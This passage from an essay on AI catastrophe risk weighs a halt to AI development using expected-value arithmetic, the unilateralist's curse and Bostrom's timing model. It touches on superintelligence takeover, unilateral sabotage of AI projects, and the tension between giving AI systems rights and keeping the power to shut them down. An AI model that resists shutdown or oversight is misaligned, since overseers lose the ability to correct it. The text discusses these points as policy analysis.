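Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance experts estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The groups would repeat this regularly to expand the list of known dangers. There is a precedent in terrorism insurance, where the American government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta.

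They argue that this method would reduce both complacency and overreaction. People would consider dangers they had missed, but they would also have to say exactly how a feared disaster would happen, and someone else would then judge whether that was plausible. The method should work best for disasters that resemble known ones, such as an attack on a power grid. Insurers know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but they have no experience that would help them estimate the chance that a superintelligence takes over.

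The possibility of unlisted harms can count for or against a halt. An unknown way for AI to cause a disaster raises *p*, but an unknown way for a halt to go wrong raises the expected harm from halting. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, which would lower *p*.

### Why a few people should not act alone

Someone who concludes that a drastic act is justified still has a reason to hesitate if others could have carried it out and chose not to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want to serve the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen.

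Suppose ten AI projects could each sabotage all the others, and that doing so would be a terrible mistake. Each project has a 90% chance of recognising this. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If sabotage first required a majority vote of the projects, the chance of the mistake would be about one in 7,000. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much.

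This counts strongly against a pivotal act by a single company, and against one country bombing another's data centres on its own judgement. It counts less against a treaty, because many governments would have to make the same mistake. They still might, especially if they relied on the same advisers.

Requiring agreement creates the opposite danger. If a halt is necessary, and ten governments each independently have a 90% chance of recognising this, the chance that all ten agree is only 35%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Someone who knows their judgement is fallible can treat other people's restraint as evidence that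 they should be more cautious. This helps only if everyone able to act is that careful, since one overconfident project could still do the damage.

The curse also applies to building superintelligence. If ten developers can each launch one, the most optimistic decides for everyone, even if the other nine think it is too dangerous. An agreed limit would protect people from that developer's misjudgment. So the reasoning against sabotage by one company also gives some support to a halt that many governments agree on.

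### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

A halt would also delay benefits that the pessimists tend to say little about. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He thinks developing AI is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, to which some people compare it.

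He considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, they could expect to live another 1,400 years, because their yearly risk of death would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true if *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, *x* would have to be below 33%.

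The choice is different if people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe now, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is below zero, it is best to launch immediately. With a 50% chance of catastrophe now, the formula gives these results:

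| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long if it is fast.

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful late, once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent but have not fully deployed it. He sums up the approach of reaching that stage quickly and then slowing down as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, developers could test the real system and use its help, so a few weeks or months might improve safety more than years of earlier work. In many of his models, the best pause at this stage lasts from a few months to a few years. If tests can show how dangerous the system is,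 he thinks developers should use the results to choose when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

If the leading developer gave up its lead in order to pause, the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this option fairly attractive, but the pause would be short if competitors were close behind. A government moratorium could last longer, but might move AI work into the military. An international ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, which might make the ban permanent. He also warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. He does not recommend a particular policy.

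His estimate of the benefits could raise the loss from the halt in the worked example. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive now and prevent nearly all deaths, about 620 million people would die because of a ten-year halt, or 7.5% of those alive today. If the loss of 100 means that everyone dies, the loss from the halt would be about 7.5 instead of 5, and *p* would have to be above 25%. For a 30-year halt, the loss would be about 22, and *p* would have to be above roughly 75%. But a longer halt might also avert more of the danger. If 30 years averted 90% of it, the threshold would fall back to about 25%.

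Most of the objections concern what Bostrom leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit points out that besides living long and well, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader argues that the conclusion that humanity should accept a large risk of extinction follows almost directly from the assumptions that only the lives of people alive today matter and that only AI can make those lives very long. Others say that Bostrom gives too little weight to medical progress without superintelligence and ignores outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever.

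Bostrom replies that he would not defend this moral view as the whole truth, and that it helps to study one part of ethics at a time. In a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. If future generations count, the answer can be very different. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and warned that selfish actors would accept a higher one. A few per cent is far below 97%, but still much too high for people who think no benefit could justify risking everyone's life.

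### What a single number leaves out

Nielsen calls "probability of doom" a conceptual hazard, meaning that merely using the phrase can cause mistakes, such as forgetting that people's choices affect the outcome. He thinks its main use is marketing.

His point applies to the worked example too. An ordinary citizen may have to treat *p* as a forecast of something they can't influence. But the head of an AI company influences *p*, because she helps decide how much ordinary safety work gets done. If she thinks failure is 30% likely, she should ask what would lower that figure before she asks whether it is low enough to continue.

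A single number can also lead people to overlook other options. Suppose strict regulation would avert 15% of the loss at a cost of 1. At a *p* of 20%, the halt is better than doing nothing by 1, but regulation is better by 2. If people can choose only one, doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 7%, regulation is best between 7% and 27%, and the halt is best above that. Someone who compared only the halt with doing nothing would choose the halt whenever *p* was above 17%.

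Nielsen's objection does not remove the need for probabilities, because anyone who says that one choice makes catastrophe less likely than another is comparing two probabilities.

### One bet or several measures

Cappelen and colleagues argue that people should choose measures based on the survival story they find most plausible. Someone who expects AI progress to stall can focus on lesser harms, such as misinformation. Someone who hopes for alignment should support technical research, and perhaps also give AI systems rights and treat them as partners, so that they have less reason to fight humans. The philosophers also suggest investing in the space industry to reduce competition for resources. Someone who relies on oversight should fund better ways to detect and disable dangerous systems.

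People who can't tell which story is right may do better with a portfolio, meaning several measures that help in different circumstances. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that only alignment research can save humanity or that only a halt to AI development can. Suppose also that, in either field, half her money would achieve 70% of what all of it would. If she spends everything on one, she has an even chance of getting the full benefit or none, which averages 50%. If she splits the money evenly, she gets 70% in either case.

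This depends on half the effort producing more than half the result. A pessimist may reply that some measures are useless unless completed. For example, a halt that covers half the world's chips might only move the race to the other half. Pessimists have another reason to prefer one large measure to many small ones, because small improvements barely raise the chance of success at the flat lower end of the logistic success curve. But a portfolio can still work when some of its parts fail, unlike the plans built on several convenient assumptions, which need every part to succeed.

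Some measures are useful in several scenarios. Better protection against theft makes it harder for careless groups to obtain a dangerous model, whether or not there is a halt. Independent tests can reveal problems that developers need to fix, and governments can use the results to decide when stronger action is necessary. Technology for checking what chips are doing would support a treaty and help enforce ordinary safety rules.

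Preparing for a halt can be worthwhile even for people who do not want one yet. Suppose *p* is either 5% or 60%, with equal chances, and people will find out which in three years. Halting now would be better than doing nothing by 4.75 on average. If they instead spent 0.5 on preparation and halted only if *p* turned out to be 60%, the average gain would be 6. However, the delay might make the halt less effective, for instance if training became cheaper. If the halt then averted only 25% of the loss, the average gain would be 4.5, which is less than the gain from halting immediately. Much of the disagreement about timing therefore depends on whether good evidence will arrive before a halt becomes harder to enforce.

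Other measures get in each other's way:

- Practical alignment work makes AI more useful and profitable, which speeds up the race. Nielsen compares it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them. He is torn about whether people should do such work, because it may also be the only way to learn how to build safe systems.
- Treating AI systems as partners may conflict with monitoring them closely and keeping the power to shut them down.
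- A measure against rogue AI may make deliberate misuse easier. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of technology that enhances the human brain, which might help people resist a rogue AI but could also create new ways to harm them.

The hardest conflict is between preventing accidents and accident leveraging, which relies on accidents to prompt a ban. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it is hard to estimate how much preventing a given accident lowers the chance of a ban, and that the effect may be negligible.

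Expected value can seem to recommend something disturbing, such as allowing an accident that kills a thousand people. Suppose *p* is 50%, so that the halt in the worked example is better than doing nothing by 10, and suppose the accident would make the halt 1 percentage point more likely. If a loss of 100 means the deaths of everyone alive, the accident would save about 8 million lives on average. But this result depends on one guess about how governments would react, and that guess could easily be too high, since the accidents of 2026 led mostly to repairs. An accident might even make governments rely more on a company that claims to have the best defences. And if people learned that safety researchers had let an accident happen, they would have good reason not to trust those researchers' advice about a ban.

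A safer way to combine the two aims is to prevent as many accidents as possible and prepare to use any that still happen. Governments could investigate serious near-misses as thoroughly as disasters, publish the findings, and draft in advance the restrictions that a given kind of failure would trigger. People could then learn from failures without a disaster happening first, though a near-miss would probably persuade fewer of them than a disaster would.
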